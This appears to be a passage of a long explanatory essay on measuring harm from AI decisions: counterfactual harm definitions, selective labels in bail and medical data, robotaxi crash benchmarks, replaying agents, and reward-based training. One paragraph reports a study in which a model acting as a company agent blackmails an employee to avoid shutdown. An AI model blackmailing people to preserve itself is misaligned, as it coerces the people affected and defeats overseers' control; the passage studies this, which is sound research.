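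The factory could also leave a few flagged bearings in place, chosen at random, and count how many fail. This is reasonable when a failure costs $20,000, but not when it would kill someone. The test becomes harder to justify as the possible harm grows, so the most valuable warnings may be among the hardest to prove necessary.

An action that prevents a disaster can also cause visible damage. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car on a highway will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds unless something changes. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control, so it steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him. If it had done nothing, Bob and the other driver would both have suffered much worse injuries. People can see Bob's injury but not the worse crash that the car prevented.

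### Defining harm as a comparison

Whether the car harmed Bob depends on what "harm" means. On the usual philosophical account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that an AI system could use when choosing. They measure an action against a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. The harm is

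harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U(actual) is the person's utility after the action taken and U(default) is the utility the same person would have had under the default. The expected value is an average over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The maximum sets the harm to zero for anyone who did at least as well as she would have under the default. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the overall gain in expected utility.

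Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is the probability that a patient dies with the treatment and would have lived without it:

- Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its harm is 0. It saves 60% of the half who would have died, a benefit of 0.3.
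- Treatment 2 kills 20% of the half who would have lived, a harm of 0.1. It saves 80% of the half who would have died, a benefit of 0.4.

Both treatments have a net gain of 0.3, so a system that maximised survival would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues think doctors would choose Treatment 1. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. Treatment 1 then scores higher whenever λ is positive.

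The harm figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how each treatment works. A trial would show only that survival was 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment, and these rates are compatible with any harm value from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify the counterfactual from outcome data alone, and that their method needs a causal model.

They also argue that no simpler rule can replace the comparison. Suppose Alice has $80 in the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up by as much as 20 times, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies her stake by 20, turning a possible $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses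 the $10 trade, however heavy the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is heavy enough. It doesn't distinguish losses it causes from the market's own ups and downs. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces her expected return, and it chooses the $10 trade if the penalty is heavy enough.

A designer could fix this example by rewarding the clever trade, but Richens and colleagues prove that such fixes aren't robust. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on what actually happens, some change in the environment would make the best action by that objective needlessly harmful, even if the system has retrained. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. The proof doesn't establish how often a deployed system would encounter such a change.

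Beckers and colleagues think that simply comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise misses some harms. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. By that comparison, the bombing made the refugees no worse off, but most people would still say the drone harmed them.

Their own definition requires that the result be worse for the person than a default level of utility, and that choosing the action instead of some alternative caused this result instead of a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If that stays fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. The harm is "strict" if the person would also really have done at least as well under the alternative.

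Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and the default is 1. The manufacturer considers two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. Bob's car never hit the stationary car. Holding that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence, so steering into the fence harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to the worse crash. Bob says his car could also have alerted him, and he could then have swerved around the stationary car unhurt. If he is right about his driving, his car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives count and what would have happened under one of them.

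Beckers and colleagues define the default as a level of utility, while Richens and colleagues define it as an action. The difference matters when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues can count the reaction as a harm. They accept that people will disagree about the default, as they do about tipping. Withholding a tip harms an American waiter who depends on tips, but perhaps not a European waiter who doesn't expect them. Richens and colleagues reply that, under this definition, harmless actions sometimes count as harmful, and that harm is too hard to compute except in simple models.

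### Objections to minimising harm

A decision-maker who gives extra weight to harm they cause will sometimes choose an option with worse results overall. Suppose a disease kills 30 patients in 100 without treatment and 20 with it, so treating all 100 saves ten lives on balance. Suppose also that 12 of the 20 who die after treatment would have lived without it. The other eight would have died anyway, so the treatment kills 12 people and saves 22. A doctor who counts each death she causes as twice as bad as a death she fails to prevent would compare 24 with 22 and withhold the treatment, and ten more people in 100 would die.

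When a decision rule gives extra weight to harm, and that weight changes the choice between two options with different expected utilities, the rule picks the option with lower expected utility. Sarvet and Stensrud question this extra weight. Withholding treatment from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would save, so they see no obvious reason to value the first more.

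The doctor also can't find out whether the treatment kills 12, because the trial's death rates of 30% and 20% are compatible with any number from 0 to 20. Under her rule, she should give the treatment if the number is below 10 and withhold it if the number is above 10. By her scoring, either option could fall short of the better one by as much as 10, withholding treatment if it kills nobody and giving it if it kills 20. Some defenders of counterfactual analysis suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, which doesn't help here because the two are equal.

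Sarvet and Stensrud prefer a definition that uses only what experiments can measure. A treatment causes "interventionist harm" if the patient's expected utility is lower with it than without it, given the relevant facts known about that patient. By this definition, the treatment in the example does no harm. They think this definition fits medical practice better, because doctors may use a treatment that trials have found no worse than the standard one, even though some patients would have done better on the standard treatment.

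Minimising harm can also lead to circular choices. Sawant and Stensrud imagine three ways to manage tuberculosis, with results ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 6 for a sixth, 3 for the rest |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would therefore end up using weak antibiotics. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. All three options have the same average rank, 3.5.

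This objection works against a rule that counts the patients harmed but ignores how badly each is harmed. It doesn't apply to a hospital that uses Richens and colleagues' definition and switches only when the expected benefit exceeds the weighted harm. If harm counts at least as much as benefit, each such switch raises expected utility, so no series of switches can return the hospital to where it started.

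The conflict between harm and overall results is harder to avoid. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected to the view that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, analysed their examples and concluded that the two ways of identifying harm "will always concur", so both sides would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That can't be true of the doctor who counts harm double, because following her rule and following the survival rates lead to opposite decisions.

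She could defend her choice as a moral one. Richens and colleagues stress that a death caused by the doctor has different ethical implications from one caused by the disease, and she might accept ten extra deaths to avoid killing 12 people. Many people will find that unacceptable. But she could also use harm only to break ties, as between Treatments 1 and 2, and then avoiding it would lead to no extra deaths. She would still need to know how the treatments work, since she couldn't learn from a trial alone which one kills.

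### What an AI system believes about its own harm

When nobody can measure the harm an AI system causes, an alternative is to estimate how much harm the system expects to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what observers can infer about this from the system's behaviour. The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had a world model, meaning an internal model of how its actions affect the world, and chose whichever action that model rates best. It also assumes that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where people observe the system.

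Even then, observers can't tell whether the system believes its decisions are fair, meaning that changing someone's race or gender would not change their result. Whatever behaviour they observe, the system could believe that its decisions are perfectly fair or that they are very unfair. The success rates do put limits on expected harm, but they generally don't determine its exact value.

The formula printed in the paper for this range doesn't match the paper's own definition of harm, because it bounds the probability that both options would succeed. If the chosen option succeeds with probability p and the baseline with probability p₀, the bounds that fit the definition are

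max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p).

For orders from A with B as the baseline, the range is 0 to 0.3. These are the limits on x from the table of suppliers, divided by 100. One purchasing agent might believe that B could never have saved a late order, and another that B would have saved every one. If both maximise on-time deliveries, both will always order from A, and the manager can't tell them apart by watching. The range narrows as the chosen option becomes more reliable. If A delivered 99 orders in 100 on time, neither agent could expect to cause harm in more than one order in 100.

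The agents might behave differently if the company told them to count harm double. Ordering from A instead of B gains 20 + x orders in 100 and loses x, so an agent that believed x was below 20 would still choose A, and one that believed x was above 20 would switch to B. The manager could then infer from each agent's choice whether it believed x was above or below 20, but only if she was sure it was weighing harm as instructed.

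Beliefs that make no difference in familiar conditions can also matter when conditions change. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. They construct two world models that fit the same patient records exactly, then suppose that every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment would now succeed 80% of the time and the second 20%. Under the other, the first would succeed 40% of the time and the second 80%. The system's choice would depend on which model it had learned, and doctors could not tell which from its past behavior.

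## Ways to estimate what the alternatives would have produced

The manager can't observe the delivery that B never made, but she can estimate how often B would have delivered on time over many orders. The best way is to run an experiment. Without one, she has to rely on records, comparisons with other decision-makers or expert guesses, which all require more assumptions.

### Randomised comparison

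Suppose half the company's orders are easy and half are difficult. A delivers 80% of easy orders and 60% of difficult ones on time, and B delivers 60% and 40%, which gives the usual overall rates of 70% and 50%. For years, a human buyer has sent 90% of the difficult orders to A and 90% of the easy ones to B. Out of 1,000 orders, each supplier gets 500. A delivers 310 on time (62%) and B delivers 290 (58%). The suppliers look almost equal because A gets most of the difficult orders.

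If the manager tosses a coin to choose the supplier for each order, the order's difficulty can't affect the choice. Both suppliers then receive about the same mixture of orders, including in ways that nobody recorded. The difference between their success rates estimates the average effect of choosing A over B, and she can calculate how far chance might have moved that estimate. As the last section explained, she still won't know what B would have done with one particular order.

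The result applies to the conditions of the trial. If B owns a single truck, it may deliver half its orders on time when it gets 500 and a much smaller share when it gets all 1,000. The result of one order then depends on where the others went, which statisticians call interference. Staff can also override the coin toss by moving urgent orders from B to A. The manager should then compare the orders according to the supplier the coin picked, which measures the effect of assigning an order to B but not the effect of B handling it.

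A court can't decide at random who goes to jail, but it can randomise whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating AI in areas where people currently trust only humans to decide. They applied it to a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others, in effect at random. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate.

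### Reusing the records of another policy

A company may already have useful records of decisions that nobody planned as an experiment. Off-policy evaluation uses the recorded results of one policy's decisions to estimate how another policy would have done. It works best when the first policy made its choices partly at random and the company recorded the probability of each choice.

Suppose an agent ordered from B with probability 0.2, and the manager wants to know how a policy of always ordering from B would have done. The inverse-propensity estimate is

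V(B) = (1/n) × Σ bᵢrᵢ / pᵢ,

where n is the number of orders in the log, bᵢ is 1 if order i went to B and 0 otherwise, rᵢ is 1 if it arrived on time and 0 if it was late, and pᵢ is the probability with which the agent would have sent that order to B. In 1,000 orders, 200 went to B and 100 of those arrived on time. Each of the 100 counts as 1/0.2 = 5, because for every order that went to B there were about four similar ones that didn't. The estimate is 100 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.5.

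Here the manager could have divided 100 by 200 and got the same answer. The weights matter when the probabilities differ between orders, as they did with the human buyer. B received 450 easy orders with probability 0.9 and delivered 270 on time. It received 50 difficult orders with probability 0.1 and delivered 20 on time. The weighted total is 270/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 500, so the estimate is again 0.5, although B's raw success rate was 58%. The 20 difficult orders delivered on time contribute 200 of the 500, so a few lucky deliveries among them could change the estimate a lot.

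This instability gets worse as B becomes rarer. The table shows this effect on the estimate from 1,000 orders if B's true success rate is 0.5.

| Probability of choosing B | Expected orders to B | Weight of each on-time delivery | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | None | No estimate |

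In the fourth row, B receives no orders about 37% of the time, and in those cases the formula returns zero. If B receives two orders and delivers both on time, the formula returns a success rate of 200%. Analysts can keep the answer within a sensible range by capping the weights or dividing by their sum, but this doesn't add information about B.

The problem gets worse when one decision leads to another. If the manager wants to know how ten consecutive orders from B would have gone, and each was chosen with probability 0.2, only about one logged run of ten orders in 10 million would match. An AI agent may make hundreds of choices in a single task, so matching runs can be even rarer.

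When the first policy never chose B, the log contains no cases of B to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that statistical corrections usually assume every case had some chance of being observed, which is rarely reasonable when experts make the decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can still produce a prediction for such a person, but it extrapolates from people who were not arrested for the crime that kept him in jail.

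The company can avoid this by sending a few orders to B at random. If it does this for 5% of 1,000 orders, it should expect about 10 more late deliveries than if it had always used A. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses when such losses are worth accepting, using a lender whose applicants all have the same unknown chance of repaying. The lender doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so if it stops lending, it never gets evidence that stopping was a mistake. If the lender cares less about later profits than earlier ones, the best policy is to lend generously at first and stop for good if the results are bad enough. If it cares only about average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of lending.

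### Correcting a model's predictions

Instead of weighting outcomes, the manager could train a model to predict whether B would deliver each order on time, and average its predictions over the whole log. This gives a steadier estimate, but it is wrong whenever the model is. The doubly robust method combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's prediction for every order and then corrects it using the model's errors on the orders that really went to B:

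V(B) = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + bᵢ(rᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ],

where mᵢ is the predicted probability that B would deliver order i on time. Suppose the model is too optimistic and predicts 0.6 for every order. It expected 120 on-time deliveries from B's 200 orders and there were 100, an error of −20. Weighted by 5 and divided by 1,000, the correction is −0.1, and the estimate falls from 0.6 to the right answer of 0.5.

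Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.5, but somebody recorded the agent's probability of choosing B as 0.25. The plain inverse-propensity estimate would be 100 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.4. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.5 because the model's errors on B's orders add up to zero, so the wrong weight has no effect. With a large log, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the probabilities are right. If both are wrong, it can fail. For example, with a prediction of 0.6 and a recorded probability of 0.25, it gives 0.52 instead of 0.5.

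Neither part of the formula corrects for information missing from the records. Suppose the agent sent orders to B only after reading that A had a strike, and the log doesn't contain the message. An analyst who later estimated the probabilities from the log would treat these orders as ordinary. If the strike also blocked B's deliveries, B would look worse than it is. A company can prevent this by having the agent choose with a random number and record the probability when it chooses. It can't do the same for a human buyer's past decisions, because nobody knows what probability she would have given to the option she rejected.

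### Bail decisions

The most studied example of this problem comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The court finds out whether a released defendant returns and whether he commits another crime, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The recorded outcomes are called selective labels because they exist only for defendants whom judges chose to release, and an algorithm trained on them learns only how risky those defendants are.

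Suppose 10% of released defendants with a certain record fail to appear. The judges jailed other defendants with the same record, perhaps because they arrived in court drunk or because a relative warned the judge. If 40% of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear, an algorithm that releases them based on the 10% figure will lead to many more missed hearings than it predicts. Guerdan and colleagues describe similar gaps in other fields. A doctor may see test results that aren't in the model's data, and a social worker may have heard something important by phone.

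In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues propose a way around this that relies on some judges releasing many more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, each judge sees about the same mix of defendants, including those whose risk is visible only in the courtroom.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 fail to appear. To test an algorithm against the stricter judge, researchers have it choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail. They know whether each of the 90 appeared, so they don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If eight of the ten failed to appear, jailing all ten would have left 80 people released and 10 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 14. Lakkaraju and colleagues call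 this method contraction because it starts with the most lenient judge's releases and reduces them.

The method shows only what happens when an algorithm adds to the lenient judge's list of people to jail. She has already jailed ten defendants, perhaps using facts that the algorithm lacks, so the test measures how well the algorithm works after she has screened the cases. An algorithm that decided every case itself might release some of those ten.

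Researchers can also use the same two judges to estimate the failure rate among the defendants they disagree on. If the lenient judge releases everyone the stricter one would, her ten extra releases account for four extra failures, a rate of 40%. If the algorithm predicted 20% for such people, the stricter judge probably knew something that the data don't contain. This inference fails if the judges differ in more than leniency. For example, if one is hard on drug cases and the other on theft, the lenient judge's releases wouldn't be the stricter judge's plus ten more people.

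Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this kind of random assignment, along with other methods, to estimate what courts could gain from an algorithm. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. These wider results matter because judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. A judge who accepted slightly more missed hearings to prevent violence would look like a poor predictor if researchers counted only missed hearings.

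These figures are upper estimates of what could happen if courts followed the algorithm. They are hardest to support for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, since there is no record of how such people behave when released. They also seem to conflict with the Wisconsin trial, in which the algorithm did worse than the judge. That trial tested a different and much simpler tool in one county, so both findings could be correct. But the Wisconsin result is a reason not to treat the New York simulation as a general result about algorithms and judges.

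Other evidence suggests that New York's judges make avoidable errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges there "make systematic prediction mistakes" about the risk of misconduct, given the defendants' characteristics. Judges could therefore make fewer mistakes, but giving them an algorithm's advice might not bring that about.

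### Bounds on what nobody observed

When a court's judges don't differ in useful ways, an analyst has to make an assumption about the jailed defendants or accept a range of answers. Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released fail to appear. The analyst wants to know how many would have failed to appear if the court had released all 1,000.

She might assume that the outcomes are missing at random, which means that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. If the records don't distinguish the defendants at all, 15% of the 200 in jail, or 30, would have failed, for a total of 150. But this assumes that judges learned nothing useful in the courtroom. Without any assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 200 could have failed, so the total lies between 120 and 320.

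Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what a regulator can still conclude from such wide ranges about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness between them. If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of defendant has some chance of release, they can estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness exactly. Without those assumptions they get bounds, but the bounds can be enough to reject an algorithm. For one way of measuring accuracy and fairness, they give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm among the best available. If none would, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the jailed defendants would have done.

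In a simpler case, we can tell which of two algorithms makes fewer errors without knowing either one's accuracy. Suppose they agree on each of the 200 jailed defendants and differ only on some of the 800 who were released. Whatever the 200 would have done if released, they add the same number of errors to both algorithms, so the observed outcomes determine which one makes fewer. If the algorithms disagree about any of the 200, the answer may depend on the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez's work is a preliminary draft, and they have yet to publish applications to real data, so it isn't clear how often courts or lenders would get a definite answer.

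### Asking experts

When nobody has tried the alternative, an analyst can ask people who know the field. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggested using decisions that experts already make consistently. Their data came from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county learns whether a child is removed from home within two years only if it investigates, so it has no comparable outcome for the other reports.

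Researchers trained a model to predict which reports child welfare workers would investigate. When it gave a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded the child as not needing removal. This made little difference to measured performance on the real data, where few reports fell below 5%. In a partly simulated version of the data, built so that the workers were right, a model trained only on investigated reports did badly on those the workers would confidently have dismissed.

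The method treats agreement among experts as evidence about outcomes, which is reasonable only if they agree because they are right. The later paper *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) warns that experts may also agree because they share a false belief or a prejudice. The data alone can't show why they agree. If every call worker wrongly dismissed reports from one kind of household, a model trained this way would learn to dismiss them too.

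*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses expert guesses about what would have happened to individual patients. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. If developers record these deaths as failures to recover, a model learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support. Its pessimistic predictions could then lead doctors to withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

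Of 2,497 patients in the study, 1,429 had no usable outcome. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these, and organ failure or another arrest had cut short the treatment of the other 562. Between three and five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories ranging from no chance to more likely than not, and most of their answers were 1% or less.

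Shen and colleagues then trained models that gave different weight to the observed outcomes and the experts' estimates. The table shows three of them. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who didn't. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC, observed patients | Brier score, observed patients | Average gap from experts, unobserved patients |
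|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

For a typical patient without an outcome, the first model's estimate of the chance of recovery was 41 percentage points away from the experts', even though the models look interchangeable in the first column. The first model was trained on patients of whom 68% recovered. The patients without an outcome were much sicker on arrival. Two-thirds of them were in the most severe category of coma, compared with 9% of those who recovered. The first model's estimates for patients without an outcome are therefore probably far too high.

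The third model agrees with the experts but is useless for the patients whose outcomes are known. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.25, much better than the model's 0.407. Even the second model does slightly worse on these patients than a constant prediction of 68%, which would score 0.218. Because the experts gave most patients almost no chance, a model can roughly match their estimates by predicting almost no chance for everyone, and Shen and colleagues found that heavy weighting partly had this effect.

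Nobody can check the experts' estimates either, and the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment. Their estimates are good enough to show that a prediction of 40% is suspicious, but a family deciding about life support may need to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%. In some cases the experts disagreed about whether it was above or below 1%. Doctors and hospitals differ in how readily they withdraw treatment, so researchers could in principle learn from those that wait longer, as they do from lenient judges. But patients don't arrive at hospitals at random, which would weaken the comparison.

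### Human drivers as a benchmark

Researchers compare the crash rate of robotaxis with that of human drivers, because nobody can repeat a robotaxi's journey with a human at the wheel and the same traffic around it. They use the human rate to estimate how often people would have crashed on the robotaxis' journeys, so the estimate is reliable only if the human journeys were similar enough.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison of this kind in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmark, the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

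The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways, which the service hardly used at the time, and is adjusted for where in each county the cars drove. To see why the adjustment matters, suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles downtown, their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi company that drives 60% of its miles downtown should be compared with 4.4, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

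The benchmark is also adjusted for unreported crashes, which is more open to dispute. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't call the police, so police records have their own selective-labels problem. The benchmark uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's more recent figures, given earlier, imply 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but the reduction would be about 73% without this correction.

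Critics also object that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic brakes. That average is the right baseline for a city that wants to know what happens if robotaxis replace a cross-section of its traffic, but a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver in a new car needs a stricter one. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars of recent model years. Claims don't depend on police reports, but they cover only crashes for which someone held the insured car liable.

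The benchmark also doesn't fully match the weather or the time of day, and a company can take its cars off the road when conditions are bad. Human staff can also advise the cars remotely, so the comparison is between human drivers and a whole service. But for the difference in injury crashes to disappear, properly matched human drivers would have to have such crashes at less than a fifth of the benchmark rate. None of these objections seems to account for an error that large, even allowing for Waymo's part in producing most of the figures. The insurers' study mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion. As RAND's calculation showed, there has still been too little driving to compare deaths.

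### Running an AI agent again

A developer can save an AI agent's state just before a decision, copy it many times, make some copies take one option and some the other, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a judge or a driver. Unlike a person repeating a decision, a restored copy doesn't remember how it went the first time.

Inside a simulator, the developer can restore the world as well, and reuse the random numbers that determine the weather and traffic so both branches face the same storm. She then sees both potential outcomes of one order, which is impossible in the real world. Reusing the numbers can also save a lot of computing. If B never succeeds where A fails, the comparison needs only about a third as many runs as it would if each branch used different random numbers.

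But her result depends on what the simulator's programmer assumed about delays. If he made the suppliers' delays independent, she will find about 15 orders in 100 that only B would deliver on time. If he made their delays depend on the same road, she may find none. Both simulators match the delivery records perfectly, so she can't use the records to tell which assumption is right.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses replay to find which step caused a group of AI agents to fail at a task. It replaces one action in the record with a corrected one, reruns the rest of the task, and looks for the earliest correction that turns the failure into a success. When leading language models tried to identify the decisive step by reading the record, their accuracy was usually below 10%, which suggests that reading the record is a poor substitute for testing the alternative.

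Replay also needs a control, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. Suppose a failed task has ten steps, and rerunning it from any step without a correction would succeed 30% of the time. If a developer tries one useless correction at each step, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. She should rerun the task from each step many times, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

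Branching can test explanations as well as actions. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model acting as a company's agent may blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. The model's written reasoning often includes sentences about self-preservation. The researchers had the model replace those sentences with different ones and continue from there. This had little effect on how often it chose blackmail, so a judge who relied on one transcript would probably have named the wrong cause.

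These methods are much weaker once an agent deals with the outside world. Restoring the purchasing agent doesn't unsend its email to supplier B, and B's sales manager will remember the first offer when the second arrives. The developer can replay the recorded messages, but only until a copy of the agent writes something new, because the record has no reply to it. She could have a language model play the supplier from that point on, but the result would depend on how well the model imitates a real supplier, and she has no real replies to the new messages to compare with the model's.

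Markets and institutions can't be reset either. Old share prices can't show how a trade would have turned out if it was large enough to move them. Submitting two different permit applications won't show an agent how the office would have decided each one alone, because officials who see both may treat them differently.

A company can still use a simulator to choose which alternatives to test on real orders. If the simulator predicts that supplier B would deliver half of the agent's orders on time, the company can send B a random 5% of real orders and compare the on-time rate with the prediction. If the simulator is right, the rate for 200 such orders should fall within about seven percentage points of the prediction 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that the simulator is wrong about B, and probably about other untested suppliers.

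## Training AI systems on results

Developers also use results to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program or a person scores what happened, and the training algorithm makes the system more likely to repeat choices that preceded high scores. A score that depends only on the final result is called an outcome-based reward.

Suppose a developer trains the purchasing agent this way, with a reward of 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. At first the agent picks A and B equally often, and 60% of its orders arrive on time, so its average reward is 0.6. The algorithm subtracts this average, called a baseline, from each reward. An on-time delivery then counts as +0.4 and makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice, while a late one counts as −0.6 and makes a repeat less likely.

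After a late delivery from A, the algorithm wrongly pushes the agent towards B. Any single order has only a 60% chance of pushing it the right way. But A's orders score 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1 on average, and B's score −0.1. Over 5,000 orders from A, the scores add up to about +500, and luck typically changes that total by only about 32. When the same kind of choice recurs thousands of times, luck mostly just slows learning.

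The baseline reduces this noise. Without it, each on-time delivery from B would push the agent towards B by a full point, and the agent would learn to prefer A only because A delivered on time a little more often. Subtracting the same number from every reward makes the pushes smaller without changing which supplier does better on average. Without a baseline, the developer in this example would need about 2.6 times as many orders to get the same precision.

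### Comparing attempts at the same task

A single baseline for all tasks would penalise the agent for getting difficult ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, avoids this by having the model attempt the same task several times. It gives each attempt a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

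Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On an easier problem that it gets right six times, a right answer has an advantage of only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

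This comparison is harder to make outside maths and programming. Nobody can place the same real order eight times, so a developer training the purchasing agent would need a simulator, which would have the weaknesses described in the last section.

The method also assigns credit crudely. *ReMaRL* (2026) explains that all the actions in an attempt share the same advantage. If a 20-step solution contains one wrong step but still reaches the right answer, the algorithm reinforces the wrong step as much as the other 19.

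Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem when luck affects the results. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model makes two forecasts, 80% and 95%. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, a rule under which the true probability scores best on average. The 95% forecast scores 0.17 higher than the 80% forecast if the event happens and 1.39 lower if it doesn't, so it scores 0.14 lower on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin. The 95% forecast scores higher 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6, and training favours it.

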